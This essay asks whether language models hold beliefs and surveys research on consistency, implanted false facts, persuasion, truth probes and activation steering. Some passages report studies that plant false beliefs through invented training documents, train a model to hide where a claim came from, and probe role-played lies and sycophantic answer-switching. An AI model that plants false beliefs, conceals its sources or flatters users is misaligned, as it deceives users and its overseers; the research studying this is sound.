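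Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this to updating on evidence. They say it is unclear what evidence would be for a system that doesn't perceive anything, and that engineers who edit a model's weights change it from outside rather than give it a reason. The point about editing is convincing, but their view seems too strict for a model with a web page in its prompt. The page can make one answer more reasonable than another, and researchers have measured whether models change their credences by the right amount in response to such text. The evidence clause requires only a suitable response of this kind.

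### The reason a model gives and the reason it acts on

Beliefs should show in a model's choices as well as in consistent answers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* compares a model's answers with its choices. In one version of the experiment, a model chooses between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug is better in some respect, so neither is plainly the right choice. The model must pick the drug likely to give patients the best five-year outcome and name the attribute that mattered most. Other versions use public policies and software.

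The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each model's choices in 400 problems of each kind:

log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = β₀ + Σ β · d

Here d is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on an attribute, β is the weight that the model's past choices imply for that attribute, and the sum runs over all four attributes. For example, suppose β₀ is 0, efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels worse on safety and otherwise equal to drug B, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the model should choose A about 38% of the time. The researchers would call safety the driver because it contributes most to the likelier choice, B.

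The researchers tested four families of fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, with and without extended reasoning. On new problems, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices, but the attribute the model named was the driver only 61.0% of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the two leading attributes were close. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% when one attribute was well ahead. The models also weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the label's border, the models named border thickness in about 0.2% of cases.

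The formula might still have identified the wrong driver, so the researchers also tested the effect of removing ratings from the problem. In 314 cases where the driver differed from the attribute the model had named, removing the driver's ratings reversed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the named attribute's ratings reversed it 36.0% of the time. In these cases, the formula was a better guide to the choice than the model's explanation was.

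The choices also depended somewhat on presentation. The researchers gave the model each problem twelve times, sometimes changing the order of the attributes or swapping the labels of the options. Two choices on the same problem agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that the models have at most a weak, local kind of "superficial belief", in Schwitzgebel's sense of a pattern in outward behaviour.

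The formula recovers something closer to a set of priorities than to a belief about the drugs. For a minimal functionalist, the main lesson is that a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what guides it, because the state that leads it to write "Safety" is sometimes not the one that did most to decide its choice. The same is true of people. Ada may say that she uses the hardware shop for its prices when she really goes because it is on her way home.

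### Facts that training puts in

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and see whether it behaves as a believer would. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible reports of recent events, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: telling the model the claim in its instructions, making precise edits to its weights with an existing technique, and training it on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world where the claim is true.

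One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking the model for the temperature, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which ought to rise if the ovens run hotter. Another language model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true one. The instructions and the invented documents usually led the model to use the false claim in tasks like these, while the precise edits mostly failed to.

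The first two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They warned it that it had learned something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. A model that had only been given instructions often abandoned the claim, while one that had learned it from the documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a separate test with Qwen3-32B. The absurd claims were the exception. The model that had been taught a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

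The results with the documents are better evidence of belief than a correct answer about vipers, because one change in training affected code, advice and estimates together. This is roughly what we would expect from the inference and guidance clauses. But the researchers wrote the documents from detailed descriptions that included some of the claim's implications, so the model may have learned a few of these directly rather than working them out.

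Slocum and colleagues also probed the models' internal states. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the false claims as true, whether they came from instructions or documents, even though the model given instructions soon abandoned those claims in an argument. The researchers then trained stricter probes to tell the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, and these detected all but the most plausible falsehoods. This doesn't prove that the models disbelieved those claims, because the probes may have picked up some peculiarity of the invented documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

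A follow-up shows how behavioural evidence can lose its value. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim before each document. After training on ten thousand claims, the model treated a new claim as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before training. It still gave in to repeated challenges more often than models that had each learned a single claim from documents.

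The model sometimes revealed where the claim came from by writing that "the provided facts" supported its answer. So Sutradhar and Roger trained it further, rewarding it for following the claim without mentioning its source. Its scores rose on several tests, but they had trained it to do nearly what those tests measure. A model that had learned not to mention the claim's source could give the same replies as one that believed the claim. They say that behaviour alone can't prove belief, and they looked for further evidence in the model's activations.

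### Pressure and evidence

Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief, but the cake model's opponent was right. If the opponent pointed out real contradictions and the model ignored them, the model was stubborn at best. People have stubborn beliefs too, so this doesn't show that the model had no belief. But the evidence clause requires a belief to change in response to suitable evidence, and a test that counts only resistance as a sign of belief can't show whether it would.

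The Bayesian rule for updating also distinguishes evidence from pressure, because a remark should change Ada's credence only if it is more likely with one closing time than with the other. Suppose a man enjoys sending people home, so he tells everyone that the shop closes at five, whatever its hours. His remark is equally likely either way, so Ada should not change her credence, however often he repeats it. But if he says it because he has just found the door locked at half past five, she should become more confident that the shop closes at five.

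Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla studied pressure of the first kind. They chose five propositions they expected to be hard to give up, including that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They then tried to talk models out of each one, first with eight models released by October 2025 and later with eight successors available in February 2026. They offered no evidence against the proposition itself. Some messages appealed to friendship or trust. Others argued that the model had only absorbed its training data and could not check it, exploited small concessions it had already made, or criticised its way of arguing.

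Every model eventually gave in. The October models typically did so within three to eight turns, often after an appeal to friendship. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that the Earth is flat when the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". The February models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals better. They often identified the contradiction the user was trying to create and rejected the premise behind it. But they also gave in to longer arguments about whether they knew anything at all. Sokol and colleagues observe that the models maintained their claims while they could produce a rebuttal and withdrew them when they no longer could. Most people, by contrast, still believe that 1 does not equal 2 even when they can't find the mistake in a trick proof that it does.

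These results show that the models can fail, but not how often. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model that gave in once the same as one that always did. They also counted suspending judgment as giving in, although it is very different from accepting a false claim, and did not report how often each happened. An appeal to friendship gives no reason even to doubt that the Earth is round. The sceptical messages have some force, since a person who learns that her sources are unreliable should become less confident in what they told her. Such an argument might justify some doubt about the shape of the Earth, but it could never justify concluding that the Earth is flat, because it offers no reason to think the sources are wrong on this point.

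The study also didn't include people, or ordinary propositions for comparison. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these propositions did not behave as core beliefs, by which they mean beliefs that much else depends on and that people protect even when they lose an argument. Minimal functionalism doesn't require core beliefs. Ada's belief about the shop, for example, is an ordinary one that she would give up as soon as she saw a new sign.

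A model's words may also change while the state behind them stays the same. The researchers told the models not to play along and excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that a model might have been pretending without saying so. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described ships that recede instead of dipping below the horizon. That description could express a belief, but it could also be fiction. A more informative test would be to ask the same model, later in the conversation, to plan the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it still planned a route over a round Earth, that would suggest its earlier agreement was politeness rather than belief.

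### Whether models are too irrational to think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that failures of rationality rule out thought altogether. In outline, the argument runs:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
2. Thinkers are by their nature rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, because if ChatGPT thought, it would have to be both rational and not rational. Whether both premises are true depends on how much "rational" demands. If a thinker must always respond correctly to her evidence, the second premise is false, since nobody does. If she only has to do so often enough to make sense as a thinker, the second premise is plausible, but the first then needs evidence that ChatGPT falls below that lower standard. A collection of its mistakes won't show that it does, and results for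 one version may not hold for the next. For example, models from February 2026 resisted pressure that had worked on their predecessors a few months earlier.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the argument for a different reason. They suggest that models probably think only by association, if they think at all, and that association is neither rational nor irrational. One thought brings up another as "salt" brings up "pepper". A minimal functionalist could count something like this as thinking but deny that it involves belief. The inference clause requires the closing time and the length of the walk to yield a time to leave, and association alone would not produce one.

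Belief can tolerate some inconsistency. Hase and colleagues warn that strict definitions exclude many beliefs that real people have. Suppose Ada knows that the shop is shut on public holidays and that Monday is a public holiday, but still plans to buy screws there on Monday. We would still say she has beliefs about the shop. She has failed to put two of her beliefs together, and she changes her plan as soon as a friend mentions the holiday.

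How Ada recovers from her mistakes matters more than how many she makes. If a chatbot gives six as a shop's closing time and then recommends a visit at seven, but corrects the recommendation when the user points out the conflict, its mistake is like Ada's. If its answer switches between five and six whenever the user rewords the question, and it can't settle on one when shown both answers, then attributing to it a belief about the closing time wouldn't help anyone predict its next answer.

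## Whether activations separate truth from falsehood

Consistent answers can't show whether a single state produces them, so researchers have looked inside models for a feature that differs between true and false sentences. In most of these experiments, they give the model sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" without asking it anything, record its activations, and train a probe to predict from the activations whether each sentence is true.

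### Reading a probability from an activation

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If h is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's reading is

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ maps a total of 0 to 0.5, a large positive total to near 1, and a large negative total to near 0. Researchers treat the result as the probability that the sentence is true.

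Suppose activations contained two numbers instead of several thousand, and a probe had w = (0.4, 0.8) and b = 0. If "the shop closes at six" produces the activation (1, 2), the total is 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2, and the reading is 0.88. If "the shop closes at nine" produces (−1, −2), the total is −2 and the reading is 0.12. Raising b would raise every reading, so b sets the point at which the probe switches from "false" to "true".

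A program sets w and b using sentences that people have labelled true or false. Without changing the language model, it adjusts both values until the readings are as close as possible to 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also tried a simpler method, which sets w to the average activation for true sentences minus the average for false ones. Either way, w gives a direction in the space of activations. If true sentences lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

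Most researchers take h from the end of the sentence, since the activations at "shop" can't yet reflect the closing time.

### Whether the probe has learned the task by itself

A running vector in Llama 3 8B contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe has one weight for each number, so it can almost always fit the labels of a thousand training sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test a probe on sentences that were not in its training data.

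This precaution isn't always enough, as *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out using probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. A probe can learn that "walk" is a verb just by memorising the word's label, and it will then label "walk" correctly in new sentences regardless of what the model represents about grammar.

A control task measures how much a probe can do in this way. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become an adjective wherever it appears, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The model can't have learned them from ordinary text, so the idea is that any success must come from the probe. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

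selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe that scores 95% on real parts of speech and 60% on random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. One that scores 97% and 92% has a selectivity of only 5, so its higher accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

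This method has problems too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests suggested it was unusually selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. If an activation makes its word very easy to identify, a probe can more easily memorise any label attached to that word.

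Control tasks have a more serious limit for research on truth, because a probe can be highly selective without detecting truth. Suppose a probe detects how often people assert a sentence, which usually goes along with the sentence being true. It would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question, but this probe's selectivity would not show that they encode truth.

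### Two early truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell published one of the first truth probes in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, about half of them true. Their probe, a small neural network with four layers, read the activations of OPT 6.7B, a model from Facebook. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The probe did fairly well, which suggested that the model represented truth in a similar way across subjects.

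Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat". Whichever is true, a probe that reads truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. If p⁺ is the reading for the plain statement and p⁻ the reading for its negation, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

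L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The term (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² penalises inconsistency. For readings of 0.8 and 0.7 it is 0.25, and for readings of 0.6 and 0.4 it is zero. On its own it would be useless, because a probe could make it zero by outputting 0.5 for everything. The other term, the square of the lower reading, prevents this by penalising a lack of confidence. It is 0.25 for a pair of 0.5s, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01.

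The formula doesn't depend on which statements are true. The method finds a way to divide each pair, and someone then has to decide which side counts as "true". The formula also pushes the readings towards 0 and 1 even when the model is unsure, so the readings can't be the model's credences and at best show which statements it accepts.

A probe could reach zero loss without detecting truth, by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations so that both groups had the same average and spread. Their probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But accuracy was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in the study that, like today's chatbots, processes text strictly from left to right.

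### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods for *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, using Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe on several subjects and tested it on scientific facts, and then on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also trained new probes on all the plain statements, including the very facts whose negations they would use in the test, together with 550 negated statements about companies. The probes' accuracy was as follows:

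| Where the probe read the model | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half the negated facts were true, so random guessing would have been more accurate than every probe in the middle column. An accuracy of 37.3% is more informative than 50%, because a researcher could reverse all the answers and be right 62.7% of the time. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences but tends to correlate with falsehood in negated ones. Results were similar for statements about companies, where accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

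Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The lowest possible score is 50%, because a researcher can always swap which side counts as true. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so it was detecting the word "not" despite the rescaling meant to hide it.

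These experiments show only that two methods of looking for a representation of truth in LLaMA 30B found something else. They leave open whether the model had one, and Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim otherwise. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that training on more negated sentences would produce better probes, but they doubt it would solve the underlying problem.

### Properties that go along with truth

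A program trained to distinguish cows from camels in photographs may learn to distinguish grass from sand instead, if all the cows in its training set stand on grass. It will then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. This problem is harder for truth probes, because researchers can easily photograph a cow on a beach but can't label statements whose truth is in dispute.

Some of the properties that Levinstein and Herrmann list, such as "true or asserted in textbooks", could even match the labels in the training sets better than truth does. One statement in Azaria and Mitchell's collection is that humans have five senses: sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch. People commonly assert this, but it isn't clearly true, since people also sense balance and the position of their limbs. If the statement is labeled "true", a probe for what people commonly assert would match the label, while a probe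 for truth may not.

Contrast-consistent search doesn't use labels, but it has the same problem, because the probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to 1. Given the sentence "the earth is round", a probe could output the probability that the earth is round and most people believe it. Given the sentence's negation, it could output the probability that this longer claim is false. The two outputs would always add up to 1, so consistency alone can't distinguish truth from truth combined with popularity, or with many other properties.

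Even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes. An investor whose uncle's share tips are reliably wrong could make accurate forecasts by always predicting the opposite. The forecasts would depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but they would not be his uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys the shares he recommends. A probe is similarly trained to turn the model's activations into correct answers, whether or not the model itself uses them that way.

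How much these results matter for belief depends on which property the probe has found. A state that registers the word "not" is not a belief about the earth. A state that tracks what people usually assert is closer to a belief, because it is reasonable for someone who knows little about a subject to believe what most people say about it. Tracking truth and tracking common opinion are the same in the artificial language of Ravfogel and colleagues, but they differ when a model reads good evidence that a common opinion is mistaken. If everyone in town thinks the shop closes at six and the model has just read a notice listing the closing time as five, a belief should move towards five, while a record of what people say should stay at six.

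### From one kind of sentence to another

Marks and Tegmark responded to the failures on negated sentences by building cleaner datasets. They wrote short, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, added their negations, and joined some of the statements with "and" or "or". They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

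In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on sentences like "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller" counterparts classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy. The two topics have so little in common that it is hard to think of a superficial feature that would explain this. In the 7B model, number sentences clustered by features such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false sentences separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction for both.

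They also ruled out the possibility that the probes were detecting how likely the text was, which often correlates with truth. Across statements that place a city in a country, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2 70B assigned to the sentence. Across the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on 10,000 unfinished passages that stated no facts and ended in either a very likely word or an unlikely one. These probes did worse than chance on some of the sets where likely sentences tend to be false, so the truth probes must have been detecting something other than likelihood. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

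Adding negated sentences to the training data helped, but they couldn't say exactly why. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found an explanation in Llama 3 8B and saw the same pattern in several other models, including Gemma and Mistral. They described the activation for a sentence about a given topic as approximately

h ≈ μ + τ g + τ s q

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, and s is 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector q also separates true from false, but it points the opposite way for negated sentences.

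The activations in the example about the shop fit this formula, with μ = (0, 0), g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2). The true sentence "the shop does not close at nine" has the activation (1, −2), and the false sentence "the shop does not close at six" has (−1, 2). The earlier probe, with weights (0.4, 0.8), gives the true one 0.23 and the false one 0.77. It did well on plain sentences by relying mostly on the second number, but that number's relation to truth reverses in negated sentences. A probe with weights (2, 0) ignores the second number and gives both true sentences 0.88 and both false ones 0.12. But training on plain sentences alone does not favor this probe.

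Researchers often score a truth direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random true sentence gets a higher reading than a random false one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means every false sentence ranks above every true one. The general direction scored 0.98 across plain and negated sentences, while the other direction scored close to 1 on plain sentences and close to 0 on negated ones. When Bürger and colleagues held one topic out of training, a probe based on the general direction correctly classified about 94% of that topic's statements, compared with about 85% for contrast-consistent search. The general direction also separated true from false among sentences joined by "and" or "or" and among sentences in German.

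The researchers also tested the probe on lies told in role play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about insects. The probe had been trained only on simple factual sentences, but it classified 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. But when the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics. So the model also has features that correlate with truth in only one subject, and a probe trained on a single subject may be detecting those.

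Results like these depend heavily on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified almost all the negated versions, but in the middle layers they classified both kinds correctly. Bürger and colleagues had used activations from layer 12 of a closely related model, where the general direction is only starting to dominate.

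Levinstein and Herrmann used an older model, more complicated probes and less uniform sentences, and any of these may explain why their results differ from later ones. Models may need several layers to apply the word "not", but that can't explain the difference, because Levinstein and Herrmann read the last few layers of their model.

Poulis and colleagues also found statements to which the directions didn't carry over. A probe trained on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on similar claims about lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained some information about the answer, but in a different form. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

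Failures of this kind count less against belief than failures on sentences containing "not". A person who glances at "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" has no opinion about it until she works it out, and the researchers hadn't asked the models to work anything out. When they put the question "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, a probe trained on one-step sums separated true from false statements about cities perfectly. The question also changed the truth directions, which for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the ones found without it. So a probe trained while a model only reads sentences may fail when the model is asked to judge them. The researchers didn't record what the models would have answered, so we can't tell whether the probes missed an opinion the models had or the models had none.

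### Fiction, flattery and towns that don't exist

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) assembled true and false statements of five types, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

This sounds like the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for, but one of the "true" statements is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. If a probe trained on chemistry and geography also classifies this sentence as true, it isn't detecting how the model represents the real world. It may be detecting whether a sentence is right by the standards of its subject, which is useful for predicting text. A believer must also distinguish fiction from fact to act on her beliefs, for example when she plans a journey.

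The probes did badly at detecting flattery. The researchers asked the model science questions and recorded its answers, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these cases in the base model but only 0.62 in the post-trained version. However, some of the switches probably weren't lies. If a stranger with a doctorate in mathematics says the answer is A, that is some evidence for A, and a model that moves towards A may be responding to that evidence, as the evidence clause requires.

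Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that a probe trained on a single kind of sentence may miss it. But one dataset begins with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The user therefore expects false statements, and the researchers count true ones as lies. A probe that succeeds on this dataset as well as on plain facts can't be detecting factual truth alone. It seems to combine truth with honesty, or with doing what the user expects.

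A probe that can only label statements true or false also has no suitable label for statements about things absent from the model's training data. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) wrote sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They mixed these with statements about real cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary probes often classified the invented sentences as true or false with high confidence, even with an added procedure that let them abstain.

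Their own probe has three outputs, for "true", "false" and "neither", and uses every token instead of just the last. It was more accurate and generalized better across datasets. They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not simply opposites, which they would be if the model placed all statements on a single scale. This refinement is useful for studying belief, because a person who has never heard of Staakess neither believes nor disbelieves that it is in Marbate.

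Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad blame part of the trouble on the assumption that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. That assumption seems harmless, because someone with no idea where Staakess is can assign 0.5 both to a statement about its location and to the negation. The problem is training a probe only on statements that are clearly true or false and then trusting its output on other statements. As they point out, an output of 0.5 might mean that the model is unsure, or only that the probe is poor. Their third category also has a weakness, because a probe could learn to recognise the strange spellings of the invented words without detecting any lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that their invented sentences need further checking.

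In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied contrast-consistent search, a probing method that needs no labels, to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" with "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Some pairs differed only by the word "not", and in a control version they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

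The probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. For the larger models, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed the researchers' two measures of consistency by about 0.3, while using reworded pairs instead of negated ones changed them by less than 0.1. This suggests that these probes were responding to the meaning of "not", an improvement on the probes that detected only the word itself.

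The probes may still have detected something other than belief, such as whether a sentence is socially acceptable to assert. That property is also on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, and here it nearly matches the distinction the researchers were testing. Sadiekh and colleagues describe their results as showing latent beliefs, but a model could separate acceptable sentences from offensive ones without representing either as true.

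### Other people's beliefs

Other studies also look for "beliefs" in activations, but these are the beliefs of people in a story. Ada may believe that the shop closes at six and that Jay thinks it closes at five. Her belief about Jay doesn't make her believe that it closes at five, but it lets her predict that he will arrive too early if he wants to get there at closing time.

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used stories of this kind. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. The sentence "the milk pitcher contains almond milk" is now true in the story, but Noor doesn't believe it. The researchers trained probes on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, one set to predict what is true in the story and another to predict what the main character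 believes.

Probes for what is true in the story reached 95% accuracy even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters. Probes for what the character believes were less accurate, at about 80% in Llama-2 13B and about 60% in Pythia 12B. Post-training raised accuracy by as much as 29 points in a smaller Llama model. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, so the probes hadn't simply memorised answers. Small changes to the prompt that didn't alter its meaning could still lower the probes' accuracy.

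If Llama-2 has a state that represents what Noor thinks is in the jug, that state is about Noor. Under minimal functionalism, it could be one of the model's own beliefs, but only the belief that Noor thinks the jug contains oat milk. The model could have that belief whether or not it believes anything about the milk itself.

A state that tracks the writer's opinion is easy to confuse with one that tracks the model's own. A model that continues a page by someone who thinks the Moon landing was a hoax can predict the text better by tracking what this writer accepts. A probe trained on encyclopaedia sentences might well be detecting the writer's opinion, because people who write encyclopaedias mostly believe what is true. On the hoax page, the two states would give different readings for "Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon".

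## Whether changing an internal state changes what the model does

A probe can correctly classify "Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon" as true even if the model doesn't use the information in its activations. Probing alone therefore can't show that a model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition. To test that, researchers change an internal state and see whether the model's output changes too.

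### Information that a model carries but does not use

Some internal states are easy to read but seem to have no effect on what the model does. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies how language models predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Suppose a shop is either busy or quiet in any given minute, and someone upstairs can hear only whether the doorbell rings. After several rings, she can infer that the shop is probably busy. The "belief" in these experiments is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, given the symbols so far.

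A linear probe could recover these probabilities from the activations. The researchers then tried patching, or replacing an activation in one run of the model with another, for example from a different run. If the model relies on the patched state, its predictions should change to match. For some sequences, the probe worked well in the first three layers, but patching had no such effect there, even when the researchers replaced the whole running vector. In the small model OLMo-2-1B, patching failed entirely although the probe was accurate.

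Overwriting an internal state may leave the model's output unchanged even if the model normally uses that state. A transformer has a vector at every position, which each layer updates, so if researchers overwrite one vector, later layers may be able to rebuild the lost information from the others. But a probe's accuracy can't show by itself whether the model uses a state.

### Adding a direction to an activation

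The simplest way to change a state is steering, which adds a vector to an activation while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction such as the truth direction, and α sets how far h moves along v. If v is the truth direction, a positive α moves the activation towards "true" and a negative α towards "false".

In the earlier example with two-number activations, the false sentence "the shop closes at nine" had the activation (−1, −2), and the general truth direction was (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives

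(−1, −2) + 2 × (1, 0) = (1, −2)

The reading of the probe with weights (2, 0) rises from 0.12 before the change to 0.88 after it. Adding a multiple of v to h will always change the reading of a probe whose weights point along v, so the important result is whether the model's answer changes too.

Suppose the researcher asks the model whether the sentence is true, and the later layers give "yes" a probability of σ(1.5h₁), where h₁ is the first number in the activation. Steering then raises the probability of "yes" from 0.18 to 0.82. If the later layers instead gave "yes" a probability of σ(0.75h₂), where h₂ is the second number, the probability would stay at 0.18. The probe's reading would rise equally in both models, but the state it reads would affect only the first model's answer.

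A changed answer still needs checking, because the push may simply make the model more likely to write "yes". The researcher can test for this by asking "Is it false that the shop closes at nine?" A model that now treats the sentence as true should answer "no".

The researcher should also try pushes of the same length in random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so a random push typically moves the activation only about 1/√4096, or 1/64, as far along the truth direction. If random pushes change the answers just as often, the truth direction has no special role, and she is probably just disrupting the model.

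The model also has to remain fluent and able to do unrelated tasks. With a large enough α, almost any push will turn the output into nonsense, which will differ from the original answer. So a good study tries several strengths and checks that a push in the opposite direction has the opposite effect.

Li and colleagues introduced an influential form of steering in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which they designed to make models more truthful rather than to test whether models have beliefs. Their method uses questions and answers that people have labelled correct or incorrect to find attention heads related to truth-telling and a direction for each head. It then shifts the activations of those heads along those directions while the model writes. They applied it to Meta's LLaMA and to Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants built on LLaMA.

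Li and colleagues push the model towards truth whatever it is writing about, which differs from changing its view of one sentence about a shop. If its answers improve, it may only have stopped repeating popular mistakes that it already represented as false, just as someone who gives up gossip becomes more truthful without changing her mind about anything. Marks and Tegmark came closer to testing belief when they shifted the activations for particular statements and changed whether a model treated those statements as true or false. The directions they found by subtracting one average from another had the strongest effects.

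### Beliefs in attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard combine probing and steering in one study of all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the running vectors and on single attention heads of several language models. They call the probes "controlled", presumably because they checked, perhaps with random labels, that the probes hadn't learned the task by themselves. Their abstract names no models or datasets and describes the results only in words, so it gives little idea of how large the effects were.

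On accuracy, they report that large models are strongly sensitive to truth. This agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found in the larger LLaMA-2 models, but in both cases it is unclear whether the probes detect truth or something like common opinion.

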